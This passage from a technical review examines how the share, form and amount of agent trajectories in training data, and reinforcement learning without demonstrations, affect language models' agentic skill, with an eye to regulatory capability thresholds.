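*AgentRefine* trains a model on trajectories that include errors, but teaches it to produce only the correct actions, including the corrections. The wrong actions remain in the history the model reads. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the wrong actions as well, its ALFWorld score fell from 48.5 to 29.9 per cent and its SciWorld score from 7.7 to 3.3.

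Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, found some value in keeping trajectories that end in failure. They had Claude Sonnet 4 answer 2,932 research questions by searching the web, and it got 1,290 of them wrong. They added 241 maths solutions and trained Qwen3-8B on different parts of the collection. They tested the results on GAIA, a set of questions that require looking things up and combining the results. The counts in the table are higher because they split some trajectories into several training examples.

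| Training data | Examples | GAIA score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,682 | 41.6 |
| Correct trajectories only | 2,030 | 39.3 |
| Random selection of the same size | 2,030 | 36.5 |

Models learned more from correct trajectories than from a random mixture of the same size. But adding the failures back raised the score by a further 2.3 points. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent can plan sensibly, search well and keep good notes before it misidentifies someone at the last step. A model that imitates the whole trajectory copies many good decisions and one bad one. In *AgentRefine*, by contrast, each error is a specific action that the checker had marked as wrong.

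The 2.3-point gain is uncertain, because this version of GAIA has only 103 questions and scores varied between runs. The team ran each model eight times, and the scores of the model trained on everything had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The gain also came entirely from the harder questions. On the easiest ones, the model trained only on correct trajectories scored higher, with 49.7 per cent against 47.1.

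The *SWE-Dev* experiments also suggest that a model learns little from each failed trajectory. Training on unchecked trajectories led to a slightly higher score than training on successful ones, but it took about seven times as many trajectories.

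## How small a share of the training mixture can agent data be?

Teams that test a small agent dataset usually fine-tune a model on that dataset only, so it makes up 100 per cent of the training mixture. Developers of general-purpose models mix trajectories with other text. In six projects that did so, trajectories made up between 1.5 and about 60 per cent of a training stage.

These teams chose their shares of agent data to build good models. A regulator would want to know the smallest share that takes a model past a capability threshold, which can be far below the share that gives the highest score.

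### The best share in 2023

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the share of agent data when they trained AgentLM, the Llama 2 models that the *AGENTBANK* researchers later used for comparison. Their agent dataset has 1,866 trajectories, averaging about five turns. Most show GPT-4 doing tasks such as household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries. The team drew the general data from a pool of 60,766 conversations between people and ChatGPT.

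The team combined the two datasets with a single weight, η, in the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

J(θ) = −η × E_agent[log π_θ(y | x)] − (1 − η) × E_general[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the response y after reading the text x, and E is the average over one of the datasets. With η = 1 the model learns only from trajectories, and with η = 0 only from conversations. (The published formula lacks the minus signs, without which training would make the good responses less likely.)

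The weight given to trajectories in training can differ greatly from their share of the records. Trajectories were 3 per cent of the records in the two collections combined, but with η = 0.2 they made up 20 per cent of the training mixture. The average trajectory therefore came up about eight times as often as the average conversation. An inspector could find the 3 per cent by counting files but would need the training settings to find the 20 per cent.

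Zeng and colleagues tried values of η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model. They chose 0.2 because it gave the best results on six kinds of task that were not in the agent data, and they used it for the larger models too. For the scores below, they scaled each task so that the models they tested averaged 1.

| Model and tasks | Before training | Conversations only (η = 0) | Mixture (η = 0.2) | Trajectories only (η = 1) |
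|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 13B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 70B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| 7B, familiar tasks | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| 70B, familiar tasks | 0.27 | 0.99 | 2.55 | 2.47 |

Training on trajectories alone made the two smaller models much worse at unfamiliar tasks. The largest model improved, but less than it did when trained on conversations alone. Even on familiar tasks, the mixture worked better than trajectories alone. The team's explanation is that narrow training can damage the general abilities agents depend on, such as planning and reasoning.

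On unfamiliar tasks, the 7B model did best with a 20 per cent share of agent data, but it did almost as well with none, and the 13B model did slightly better with none. The team also chose η on the same tasks it reports, which slightly inflates the mixture's results. If a regulator had set the capability threshold at 0.6 on this scale, no agent data would have been needed to reach it on the unfamiliar tasks. Some would have been needed on the familiar tasks, where the 7B model scored only 0.38 without trajectories.

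Newer models score far higher than these. On WebArena, which sets tasks on working copies of websites, AgentLM-70B scored 3.8 per cent and GPT-4 scored 6.3. A 14-billion-parameter model from the *TrajLong* experiments scored 30.3, about eight times as much as AgentLM with a fifth of the parameters. The two teams may have run the test differently, but that would hardly explain so large a gap. The best value of η could easily have changed too. The 70B model lost much less from training on trajectories alone than the smaller ones did, so a strong modern model may need less general data to prevent such losses.

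### Ten per cent of NVIDIA's mid-training

Singhal and colleagues made trajectories 10 per cent of a 500-billion-token mid-training run for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model. About two-thirds of the run is ordinary software material, mainly pull requests and whole repositories, and another 20 per cent repeats pretraining data. The team drew the 50 billion trajectory tokens from a collection of over a million trajectories totalling 39 billion tokens, so the model saw some of them more than once.

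The team wanted to keep the share between 10 and 15 per cent to protect the model's later gains from reinforcement learning. Long fine-tuning on synthetic examples can reduce those gains, and mid-training on many trajectories would add to that kind of training. The choice of 10 per cent therefore reflects caution more than how much agent data a model needs, and the team did not compare it with 5 or 1 per cent.

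They did compare it with zero, in a shorter experiment of 100 billion tokens. They trained one copy of the model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without trajectories. They then gave both copies, and a third that had skipped mid-training, the same agent fine-tuning. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on a single attempt. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of software issues in several programming languages.

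| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Including trajectories added 3.0, 2.5 and 6.6 points. The 6.6-point gain was on Terminal-Bench, where mid-training without trajectories had lowered the score, so the full mixture scored only 2.2 points higher than no mid-training. Singhal and colleagues ran each version of the training once, and warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, especially on Terminal-Bench.

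These figures are very weak evidence of where the model's agentic skill came from, because every copy was also fine-tuned for 100 billion tokens on a set of about 430,000 agent trajectories. Even the copy "without trajectories" had learned from hundreds of thousands of them before the team tested it. The experiment measures what roughly 10 billion tokens of trajectories add when a model is about to get many more. Testing a model that had the 10 per cent share and no agent fine-tuning afterwards would show much better what the share does by itself.

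The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified came from tests in OpenHands, and the benefit was larger in other scaffolds. The average score across six scaffolds rose from 49.9 per cent without trajectories to 59.8 with them, and the score in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, rose from 45.9 to 61.1. The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, which probably taught the model to handle different interfaces. The team points out that it can't separate the effect of the variety of scaffolds from the effect of having trajectories at all.

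The longer run also shows that the amount of agent data can grow while its share stays the same. Trajectories made up 10 per cent of mid-training in both runs, so going from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens added about 40 billion trajectory tokens, while all the other data grew fivefold too. After fine-tuning, the model solved 64.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the longer run, compared with 64.1 per cent with the shorter one, and its SWE-bench Multilingual score was 5.4 points higher. A rule that capped agent data at 10 per cent would not distinguish between the two runs.

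The share of agent data also doesn't show which parts of a trajectory the model learns to write. NVIDIA's model learned to write only the agent's own turns, as is usual. In an experiment with an earlier fine-tuning recipe, the team had it learn the tools' responses as well, and its SWE-bench Verified score fell from 37.8 to 27.5 per cent, though the trajectories and their share of the mixture were the same. The effect evidently depends on the recipe, because the *TrajLong* team found almost no difference in a similar comparison, with 53.6 per cent when the model learned everything and 53.2 when it learned only the agent's side.

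### A majority of one stage and 2 per cent of the whole

Trajectories make up about 60 per cent of the last stage of mid-training for *Youtu-LLM*, a 2-billion-parameter model from Tencent. They total 200 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the 10.8 trillion that the model trained on before fine-tuning. The 60 per cent figure is probably more informative, because the model trained on the trajectories together, at the end, as the learning rate fell towards zero. The developers noticed larger gains when trajectories came after general training on long texts than before it.

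Under a strict definition of an agent trajectory, only 155 billion of the 200 billion tokens would count. Of the rest, 25 billion are ordinary reasoning that a language model rewrote under headings such as "plan", "action" and "reflection". The other 20 billion record a program made of several modules working through maths problems, with no outside environment to respond to it.

The team tracked the model through this stage with APTBench, a set of multiple-choice and fill-in questions based on agents' work. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and much of the improvement came within the first 34 billion. The paper describes this as about 20 per cent of the total, but it is 10 per cent of the stage's 340 billion tokens. If the 34 billion counts all tokens, and trajectories were 60 per cent of the stage throughout, it included about 20 billion trajectory tokens.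 It may instead count only trajectories, which would make it 17 per cent of the stage's 200 billion trajectory tokens, close to the paper's figure.

On either reading, we would expect an early gain on a log curve. Nor is 20 billion tokens a small dataset, since it would be half a million trajectories at 40,000 tokens each. APTBench also doesn't require the model to carry a task through, so it measures something short of agentic skill.

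The tests after fine-tuning are more direct. The finished model solved 17.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with agent mid-training and 12.4 per cent without it. Agent mid-training also raised the tau2-bench score by 2.5 points but lowered the BFCL score by 1.3. The version without agent mid-training seems to have skipped the last stage, so it trained on 340 billion fewer tokens overall. Some of the 5.3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from the additional training rather than from the agent data.

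The lower of these scores is arguably more useful here, because that version of the model was trained on trajectories mainly during fine-tuning, where agent tasks made up 10 per cent of the first stage and an unstated share of the second. It still solved about one issue in eight, while Qwen's released 4-billion-parameter model, which is twice the size, solved 5.7 per cent in the same tests. A modest share of agent data in fine-tuning seems to have been enough for a very small model to solve some issues, although nobody tested a smaller share.

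### What surrounds the trajectories

*MidTool*, from the University of Washington and the software company Snowflake, comes closer to taking a mixture apart. Its 20.3 billion tokens of mid-training data have three components:

- 10.8 billion tokens are web pages, PDFs and code with information about software tools.
- 7.7 billion tokens are exercises that a language model wrote from those documents. Many ask a single question, such as which tool to use or what to enter in it, and others play out a short episode of several turns.
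- 1.8 billion tokens are "native" trajectories, which start from real tool definitions or from agents' recorded runs.

The native trajectories are 9 per cent of the mixture. If the exercises also counted as agent data, the share would be as high as 47 per cent. The exercises contain tool calls, and the longer ones also contain responses, but a model invented those responses from the documentation, and none came from an environment. Anyone drafting a limit on agent data would have to decide in advance whether to count the exercises.

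The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on different combinations of data, then fine-tuned every version on the same 100,000 tool-use examples. The shares in the table hold only if each version used all of the components listed. MCP-Universe tests agents on tasks that they must complete through real online services.

| Mid-training data | Native share | BFCL | tau2-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
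| None | – | 39.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Documents | 0% | 42.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Documents and native trajectories | 14% | 47.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Documents and exercises | 0% | 44.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| All three | 9% | 50.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Adding the native trajectories to the documents made the model better at calling functions, which is most of what BFCL measures. On the two benchmarks with longer tasks, the model did worse than with documents alone or with no mid-training. Adding the exercises as well reversed these losses, and this full mixture was the only one to beat no mid-training on all three benchmarks.

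The same 1.8 billion tokens of trajectories hurt performance on two tests at 14 per cent of the mixture, but were in the mixture with the best result at 9 per cent. This difference should not be credited to the lower percentage alone. The exercises train skills that the trajectories require, such as finding the right argument for a function in messy documentation, and the team thinks the two kinds of data complement each other. The effect of a given share of agent data seems to depend on what the model learns from the rest of the mixture.

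Changing the share of agent data probably won't fix some of the mixture's other limits. Every version of the model scored zero on the web-search tasks in MCP-Universe, including those trained further with reinforcement learning. The developers conclude that the model needs training trajectories specific to this kind of long search.

In *TrajLong*, material from trajectories makes up a quarter of the mid-training mixture, or 10 billion of 40 billion tokens. *TrajLong* varies the form of this material but keeps its share constant. After the same fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 53.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified when mid-trained on plain trajectories and 54.4 per cent when mid-trained on reading exercises made from them. It solved 50.3 per cent with plain trajectories of web searches and 52.4 per cent with plain trajectories of programming.

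Mid-training raised the model's score by 11 or 12 points, from 42.1 per cent. The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from the trajectories, because no model in it was mid-trained only on the other 30 billion tokens, which include code, repositories and long books. Those tokens could account for a good part of the gain, and training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens could account for some of it too.

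In a second experiment, the team skipped mid-training and put the exercises about reading demonstrations into the fine-tuning data. The exercises made up 30 per cent of the mixture and replaced some of the original examples, most of which probably showed agents at work. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, still rose from 24.2 to 31.1 per cent. The full recipe with mid-training reached 36.4 per cent.

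### A few per cent

The lowest shares of agent data among these projects are in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a fully open model with 7.4 billion parameters from the Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute. Agent data makes up 1.5 per cent of the tokens in the first stage of its mid-training and 3.3 per cent in the last. The three stages total 600 billion tokens. If the middle stage's share lies between those two, the agent data comes to between 12 and 17 billion tokens, or roughly 0.3 per cent of everything the model had trained on by then, including pretraining.

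Agent data is also 3.54 per cent of the 4.9 million examples used for fine-tuning, or about 174,000 examples. If these averaged 20,000 tokens, they would be about 18 per cent of the 19.5 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set.

Keeping agent data at a few per cent of the training mixture through mid-training and fine-tuning was evidently enough to produce a research agent that is capable for its size. The fine-tuned model answers 63.1 per cent of the questions in WebWalkerQA, which require moving through websites, and 19.4 per cent of those in BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find online. These scores were measured before any reinforcement learning, so they reflect what the model learned from recorded examples.

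The agent data was still large in absolute terms, though. The fine-tuning examples alone include 20,217 research trajectories, each in two versions, and about 60,000 trajectories from software engineering. A small percentage of a very large training run can be far more data than an entire small run. Zeng and colleagues, for example, gave trajectories a weight of 20 per cent but had only 1,866 of them.

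*ZGCM-1* also tested the order of training. One version of the model was trained on general data first and agent data afterwards, while another was trained on both together throughout. The second was the better agent. Fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model less reliable in its interactions, which agrees with the result for the smaller AgentLM models three years earlier. If both versions used the same data, they differed in quality despite having the same overall share of agent data.

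### The smallest share that would be enough

Let S(p) be a model's score after a training run of fixed length on a mixture containing a share p of agent data, and let L be the capability line. The best share is the p that maximizes S(p), while the smallest sufficient share is the lowest p for which S(p) is at least L.

In a training run of fixed length, every trajectory displaces other text. The best share of trajectories is the one at which adding another would do as much harm, by displacing that text, as good. The smallest sufficient share, unlike the best share, depends entirely on the capability threshold, and it may be zero. Qin and colleagues' staged model solved 10 per cent of SWE-bench Verified before training on any trajectories, so it needed none to reach any threshold below that.

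The next table compares the six projects. Of the comparisons described here, only the AgentTuning sweep tests a series of shares. The others either compare one share of agent data with none, or keep the share fixed and change something else.

| Project | Stage | Share of agent data | Amount of agent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, AgentLM | Fine-tuning | 20% by weight | 1,866 trajectories |
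| Singhal and colleagues | Mid-training | 10% of tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| *Youtu-LLM* | Last stage of mid-training | About 60% of tokens | About 200 billion tokens |
| *MidTool* | Mid-training | 9% of tokens, or up to 47% with exercises | 1.8 billion tokens, or up to 9.5 billion |
| *TrajLong* | Mid-training | 25% of tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| *ZGCM-1* | Mid-training | 1.5% to 3.3% of tokens | 12 to 17 billion tokens |
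| *ZGCM-1* | Fine-tuning | 3.5% of examples | About 174,000 examples |

A regulator would learn more from an experiment missing from these comparisons, in which several copies of a model were trained on the same set of trajectories, say 500. Each copy would train on every trajectory the same number of times but with a different amount of general data mixed in, so that the trajectories' share of the mixture fell from 100 per cent to 10, 1 and 0.1. If the copies performed about equally well, the number of trajectories would matter rather than their share, and a percentage limit would be useless. If skill faded as the share fell, there might be a share below which the trajectories had little effect.

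The AgentTuning sweep used the same 1,866 trajectories throughout, but lowering η, the share of agent data in the mixture, also meant that the model spent less of its training on each one. *MidTool* comes closer to isolating the effect of the share, since the last step in its table adds 7.7 billion tokens and leaves the set of native trajectories unchanged. Scores went up, but the added data also contained a lot of tool use.

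Either result is plausible. General data protected the smaller AgentLM models from the damage caused by training on trajectories alone, and it might also protect a model trained on only a few trajectories. But a model that takes a thousand steps of ordinary training for every step on a trajectory could lose habits it never needs for ordinary text.

Such small quantities of agent data are far below the range that these projects cover. Pan and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter model past 20 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with 491 programming trajectories, or about 9.3 million tokens. In a mid-training run of 100 billion tokens, those trajectories would be less than 0.01 per cent of the mixture, about a thousandth of NVIDIA's share.

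A developer can avoid diluting the 491 trajectories, however, by training on everything else first and fine-tuning on them at the end. Pan and colleagues did roughly this with a model that Qwen had already finished. The trajectories would still be a tiny share of the developer's total data, but they would make up all of the last stage. The *ZGCM-1* result suggests that this order produces a somewhat worse agent than mixing the data throughout, though it might be good enough for a developer who only wants to get a model past 20 per cent.

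## Can agentic skill come from training data that contains no trajectories?

Developers can try to build an agent without recorded trajectories in two ways. One is to use ordinary questions and answers to teach a model the separate skills an agent needs, such as finding a bug or writing a test. The other is to let the model practise on tasks with automatic checks, so that the only trajectories are those it produces during training. Practice has made some models much better agents without any demonstrations, but it tends to fail when the model almost never succeeds at the tasks at the start. Teaching the separate skills also looks promising, although the main experiment also used a lot of simulated agent data.

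### Teaching the parts of the job separately

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair software through a fixed procedure called Agentless, in which a program decides each step. The program gives the model an issue and a list of the project's files, and prompts it to pick the files that need changing. It then provides the contents of those files and prompts the model for the edit. Two similar prompts get the model to write a test that reproduces the bug. The model answers each prompt in a single response, without calling tools or seeing the results, so a tools-only rule would presumably allow all of this.

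The team, led by researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, started from the base model Qwen2.5-72B and mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens built from GitHub issues and code changes. They then fine-tuned it on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so that it would think at length before answering. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on the editing and test-writing questions, reinforcing edits that passed the project's tests. The finished model solved 48.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote one fix and one test per issue. It solved 60.4 per cent when it wrote 40 of each and a program ran them against each other to pick the best fix.

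To find out how few trajectories would turn Kimi-Dev into an agent, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on trajectories from the *SWE-smith* project, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairs synthetic bugs, and ran it in SWE-agent. They did the same with the original base model and the checkpoints saved after mid-training and after training on the reasoning examples. They trained each of the four models on 0, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,016 trajectories.

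The finished model needed only 100 trajectories to match the base model's best score, which had taken all 5,016. It trained on 8.4 million tokens instead of 403 million, 48 times fewer. Both totals come to about 80,000 tokens per trajectory, above the 64,000-token limit on training examples, so they probably include repeated passes. The smallest fine-tuning runs took several minutes and the largest about two hours.

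The paper shows the scores for each dataset size only in a graph, but its other numbers allow an estimate. The team ran each fully fine-tuned agent three times on the 500 issues, making 1,500 attempts. The agent built from the base model succeeded in 578 attempts, or 39 per cent, and the one built from Kimi-Dev succeeded in 718, or 48 per cent, close to its published score of 48.6. With a hundred trajectories, Kimi-Dev therefore seems to have reached roughly 39 per cent. A smaller model without this preparation reached 20.6 per cent after training on Pan and colleagues' 491 trajectories.

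The skill that carried over was mostly bug fixing. Yang and colleagues checked how each agent would have done if it had submitted its first complete fix without testing it. The agent built from the base model would have succeeded in 484 attempts, and the one built from Kimi-Dev in 605. Testing and revising added 94 successes for the base model's agent and 113 for Kimi-Dev's. So 121 of the Kimi-Dev agent's 140 extra successes came from better first fixes, which Kimi-Dev had been directly trained to write.

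Kimi-Dev was somewhat better at recovering from failure than the agent built from the base model. It rescued 13 per cent of the attempts in which the first fix was wrong, compared with 9 per cent for the other agent. It also kept making progress after 70 steps, whereas the other agent gained little after about 50. The rescue rates are only a rough measure of recovery, because testing and revising a fix includes writing tests, which Kimi-Dev had also practised.

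One bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows what an agent can do that the fixed procedure can't. The cause was a missing declaration in a parent class that the bug report did not name. In 40 attempts with the fixed procedure, Kimi-Dev never chose the right file. As an agent, it ran a short script and saw that its first fix had not worked. It then listed all the parent classes and found the one without the declaration. The agents built from the other three checkpoints also saw that their first fixes had failed, but none found the right class.

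### The simulated agents in the preparation

Before Kimi-Dev was trained on any of the 5,016 trajectories, its mid-training had already included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent sessions. In these sessions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct looked for the cause of an issue by calling tools that opened and searched files. The team then turned the human developers' changes into the agent's next steps, with each developer's note as the reasoning and the change as a tool call. They also added episodes in which the agent opens the wrong file and concludes that the file doesn't need to change. No code ran in these sessions, but they count as agent trajectories because they contain reasoning, tool calls and results over several steps.

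Simulated sessions made up half of the mid-training set's 20 billion tokens of synthetic data, and single-turn reasoning about which files to change made up the other half. Yang and colleagues repeated all of this data four times, so it accounted for about 80 billion of the 150 billion mid-training tokens. The simulated sessions alone came to about 40 billion tokens, or 27 per cent of mid-training, which is roughly a hundred times the agent data used in training on all 5,016 trajectories. As with LIMI, the small trajectory count leaves out most of the agent data behind the result.

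Mid-training also seems to explain much of the saving. When both were trained on 200 trajectories, the checkpoint from just after mid-training did about as well as the finished Kimi-Dev. None of the four checkpoints in the comparison was mid-trained without the simulated sessions, so the comparison doesn't show how much those sessions mattered.

The later stages are better evidence that single-turn skills carry over, because they added no agent data. The checkpoint trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better as an agent than the mid-trained one, both before any fine-tuning on trajectories and after a single weight update. The finished model also did better than the mid-trained one, but worse than the checkpoint trained on reasoning. The team suspects that reinforcement learning had fitted it too closely to the format of the fixed procedure.

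Single-turn practice therefore seems to help most when a model has had little recent agent training, as would be the case under a tools-only rule. It is unclear how much it would help a model that had never trained on trajectories, because all three prepared checkpoints had already trained on the 40 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues' staged model is cleaner evidence on that question, since it solved 10 per cent of SWE-bench Verified before training on any trajectories.

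The saving in trajectories may also be smaller on other kinds of software. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer issues and on issues in nine programming languages other than Python. The prepared models again did better with few trajectories, but the base model closed much of the gap as the number grew.

### Trajectories that training creates

*Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs agentic reinforcement learning and records the trajectories as the model produces them. Each step's record holds what the model saw, what it did, what the environment returned, the reward, and what the model saw next. In the simplest version, training uses each trajectory only for the next weight update, so a developer could delete it afterward.

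Many teams use a method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and every action in attempt *i* gets the same credit:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at the task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Actions in the successful attempts get a credit of +1.73 and become more likely, while actions in the failed ones get −0.58 and become less likely.

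If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore depends heavily on the starting success rate. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeds in 23 per cent of attempts would solve about 88 per cent of tasks at least once in eight tries. That share would fall to 34 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent, and to less than 1 per cent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual shares would be lower.

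Reinforcement learning can still work from a low starting score in a simple environment. Cheng and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on household chores in ALFWorld, and the share of tasks the model completed rose from 7 per cent with prompting alone to 81 per cent. On the benchmark's set of unseen tasks, it rose from 3 to 75 per cent.

### When is practice enough without demonstrations?

Raoof and colleagues, who built the 95 datasets of equal size, also compared three ways of training Qwen3-8B: reinforcement learning alone, demonstrations alone, and demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. The demonstrations were 10,000 trajectories of GLM-4.7 working on tasks from *SWE-smith*. Scores in the table are percentages, and the first two columns each cover 100 tasks.

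| Training | SWE-bench Verified sample | Short terminal test | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Demonstrations alone | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| Both | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at software issues but better on the short terminal test. The team thinks Qwen3-8B was too weak in their scaffold to benefit. The scaffold was part of the problem, since the same untrained model solves 13.2 per cent of the full SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold that suits it best. After training on the demonstrations, reinforcement learning added 12 points on the sample.

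The tasks that produced this gain are programming-contest puzzles, rewritten so that each asks for a single Python function and comes with tests. They look nothing like agent data, since a typical solution is about 20 lines long and there is only one file to edit and no project to explore. The same puzzles had ranked near the bottom as a source of demonstrations but came first for reinforcement learning. Tasks from *SWE-smith* raised the score only from 23.7 to 24.3 per cent.

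Raoof and colleagues think the puzzles worked because they were short but challenging. During training, the model stopped going through long loops of thinking and searching, and learned to look around briefly, write a fix and submit it. This habit carries over to real projects, even though the puzzles contain none of those projects' code.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and about 5,000 puzzles scored 27.9 per cent. The team's model trained on 100,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning, scored 27.4. On average, the puzzles roughly made up for the 90,000 missing demonstrations. But on the full SWE-bench Verified, the model with more demonstrations scored higher, 38.9 to 31.9.

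Larger models have gained agentic skill without demonstrations. In the best-known example, *DeepSWE* (2025), Together AI and the research group Agentica trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on 4,500 software tasks, using 64 high-end GPUs for six days. The reward was 1 if the model's fix passed the tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23 to 42.2 per cent. That is slightly higher than the 40.2 per cent that *SWE-smith* reached by training a different 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 trajectories from Claude.

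*SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports a similar gain from the same starting model. An earlier model from that project, which started from Qwen3-14B, improved much less, according to a comparison in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The table shows these results beside those of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Experiment | Starting model | Before | After |
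|---|---|---|---|
| *SkyRL-Agent* | Qwen3-32B | 24.4 | 39.4 |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 42.2 |
| Earlier SkyRL model | Qwen3-14B | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5.3 | 1.0 |

The models that started higher gained more, as expected from the formula for credit. But the table has only four results, from different tasks and scaffolds, so the pattern could have other explanations, such as model size or improvements in the method between the two SkyRL projects.

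Together AI's failed experiments are also consistent with this. The team gained little from training on tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-Gym because the model often failed every attempt at a task. The tasks that worked came from R2E-Gym and let the model progress from easier problems to harder ones.

One of the failures is harder to reconcile with the 8-billion-parameter results. Together AI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude and then applied reinforcement learning, but the model did not improve in 100 rounds. Models fine-tuned this way already scored nearly 40 per cent, so they may have had less room to improve. Raoof and colleagues likewise conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when a model has had only moderate training on demonstrations.

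*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how unpredictable the minimum starting skill can be. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never succeeded at either online shopping in WebShop or school science experiments in SciWorld. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised its WebShop score to 34.4 per cent, but its SciWorld score stayed near zero even after extensive training. The researchers had to fine-tune it on expert demonstrations first, which raised its SciWorld score to 18 per cent, and reinforcement learning then roughly doubled that.

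Together AI describes its model as trained "from scratch", but training started from Qwen3-32B, a finished model whose initial skill may have come partly from agent trajectories. The same doubt applies to the environment collection *SWE-Universe* (2026), where reinforcement learning raised a Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32 to 42 per cent. These experiments show that a developer can greatly improve an agent without collecting any trajectories. To show that practice can create agentic skill, an experiment would have to start from a model known to have been trained on no trajectories, such as Qin and colleagues' stage 2 checkpoint.

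### Practice that needs no working software

*One Tool Is Enough* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent only to find the code that needs changing, which avoided the overhead of running tests on real software. The agent, RepoNavigator, has a single tool, which jumps from a name in the code to where the project defines it. The agent follows these links from file to file, then lists the functions it predicts are at fault.

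A program scores the list by comparing it with the functions that the human developers changed. Half of the reward is the overlap between the two lists, which is twice the number of functions in common divided by the combined length of the lists. The other half is the share of the agent's tool calls that worked. If the developers changed two functions and the agent names three, including both of those, the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. If nine out of ten tool calls worked, the total reward is 0.85.

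Zhang and colleagues trained on about 4,000 issues from *SWE-smith*. They had dropped every issue on which a 7-billion-parameter model scored zero in all 16 attempts, so here too the model needed some initial success. They describe the training as starting directly from a pretrained model, but they used the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5, not the base models.

The agents became clearly better at finding the right functions. The table shows the number of functions on both lists as a percentage of all functions on either list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.2 with the same tool.

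| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.2 | 32.3 |

The improvement in search made almost no difference to the number of bugs fixed. When the team passed the 14-billion-parameter agent's lists to the part of Agentless that writes repairs, the share of issues resolved rose from 14.74 to 15.03 per cent, or about one more issue in 500. This model had improved least at search, so the larger gains at other sizes might have helped more.

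### Does practice in one kind of work help with others?

A model that can only fix Python bugs would matter less for a rule aimed at general agents. Liu and colleagues tested how far practice in one environment improves performance in others by training their Llama model in one environment at a time and testing it in all four. The table shows success rates for the version whose training began with demonstrations. Bold scores are for the environment the model trained in, and combine its starting score with the reported gain.

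| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld (chores) | WebShop (shopping) | Sokoban (box puzzles) | SciWorld (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

The model improved a great deal in the environments it was trained in and got worse in all the others, even similar ones. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, yet training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18 to 10 per cent. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less harm.

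The demonstrations made some of the model's skills more durable. They covered chores, shopping and science, though the ones for chores and shopping were the model's own unfiltered attempts. Practice in Sokoban reduced the model's shopping score from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent without the demonstrations, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent with them. The demonstrations did not cover Sokoban, and the model's skill at it became more fragile.

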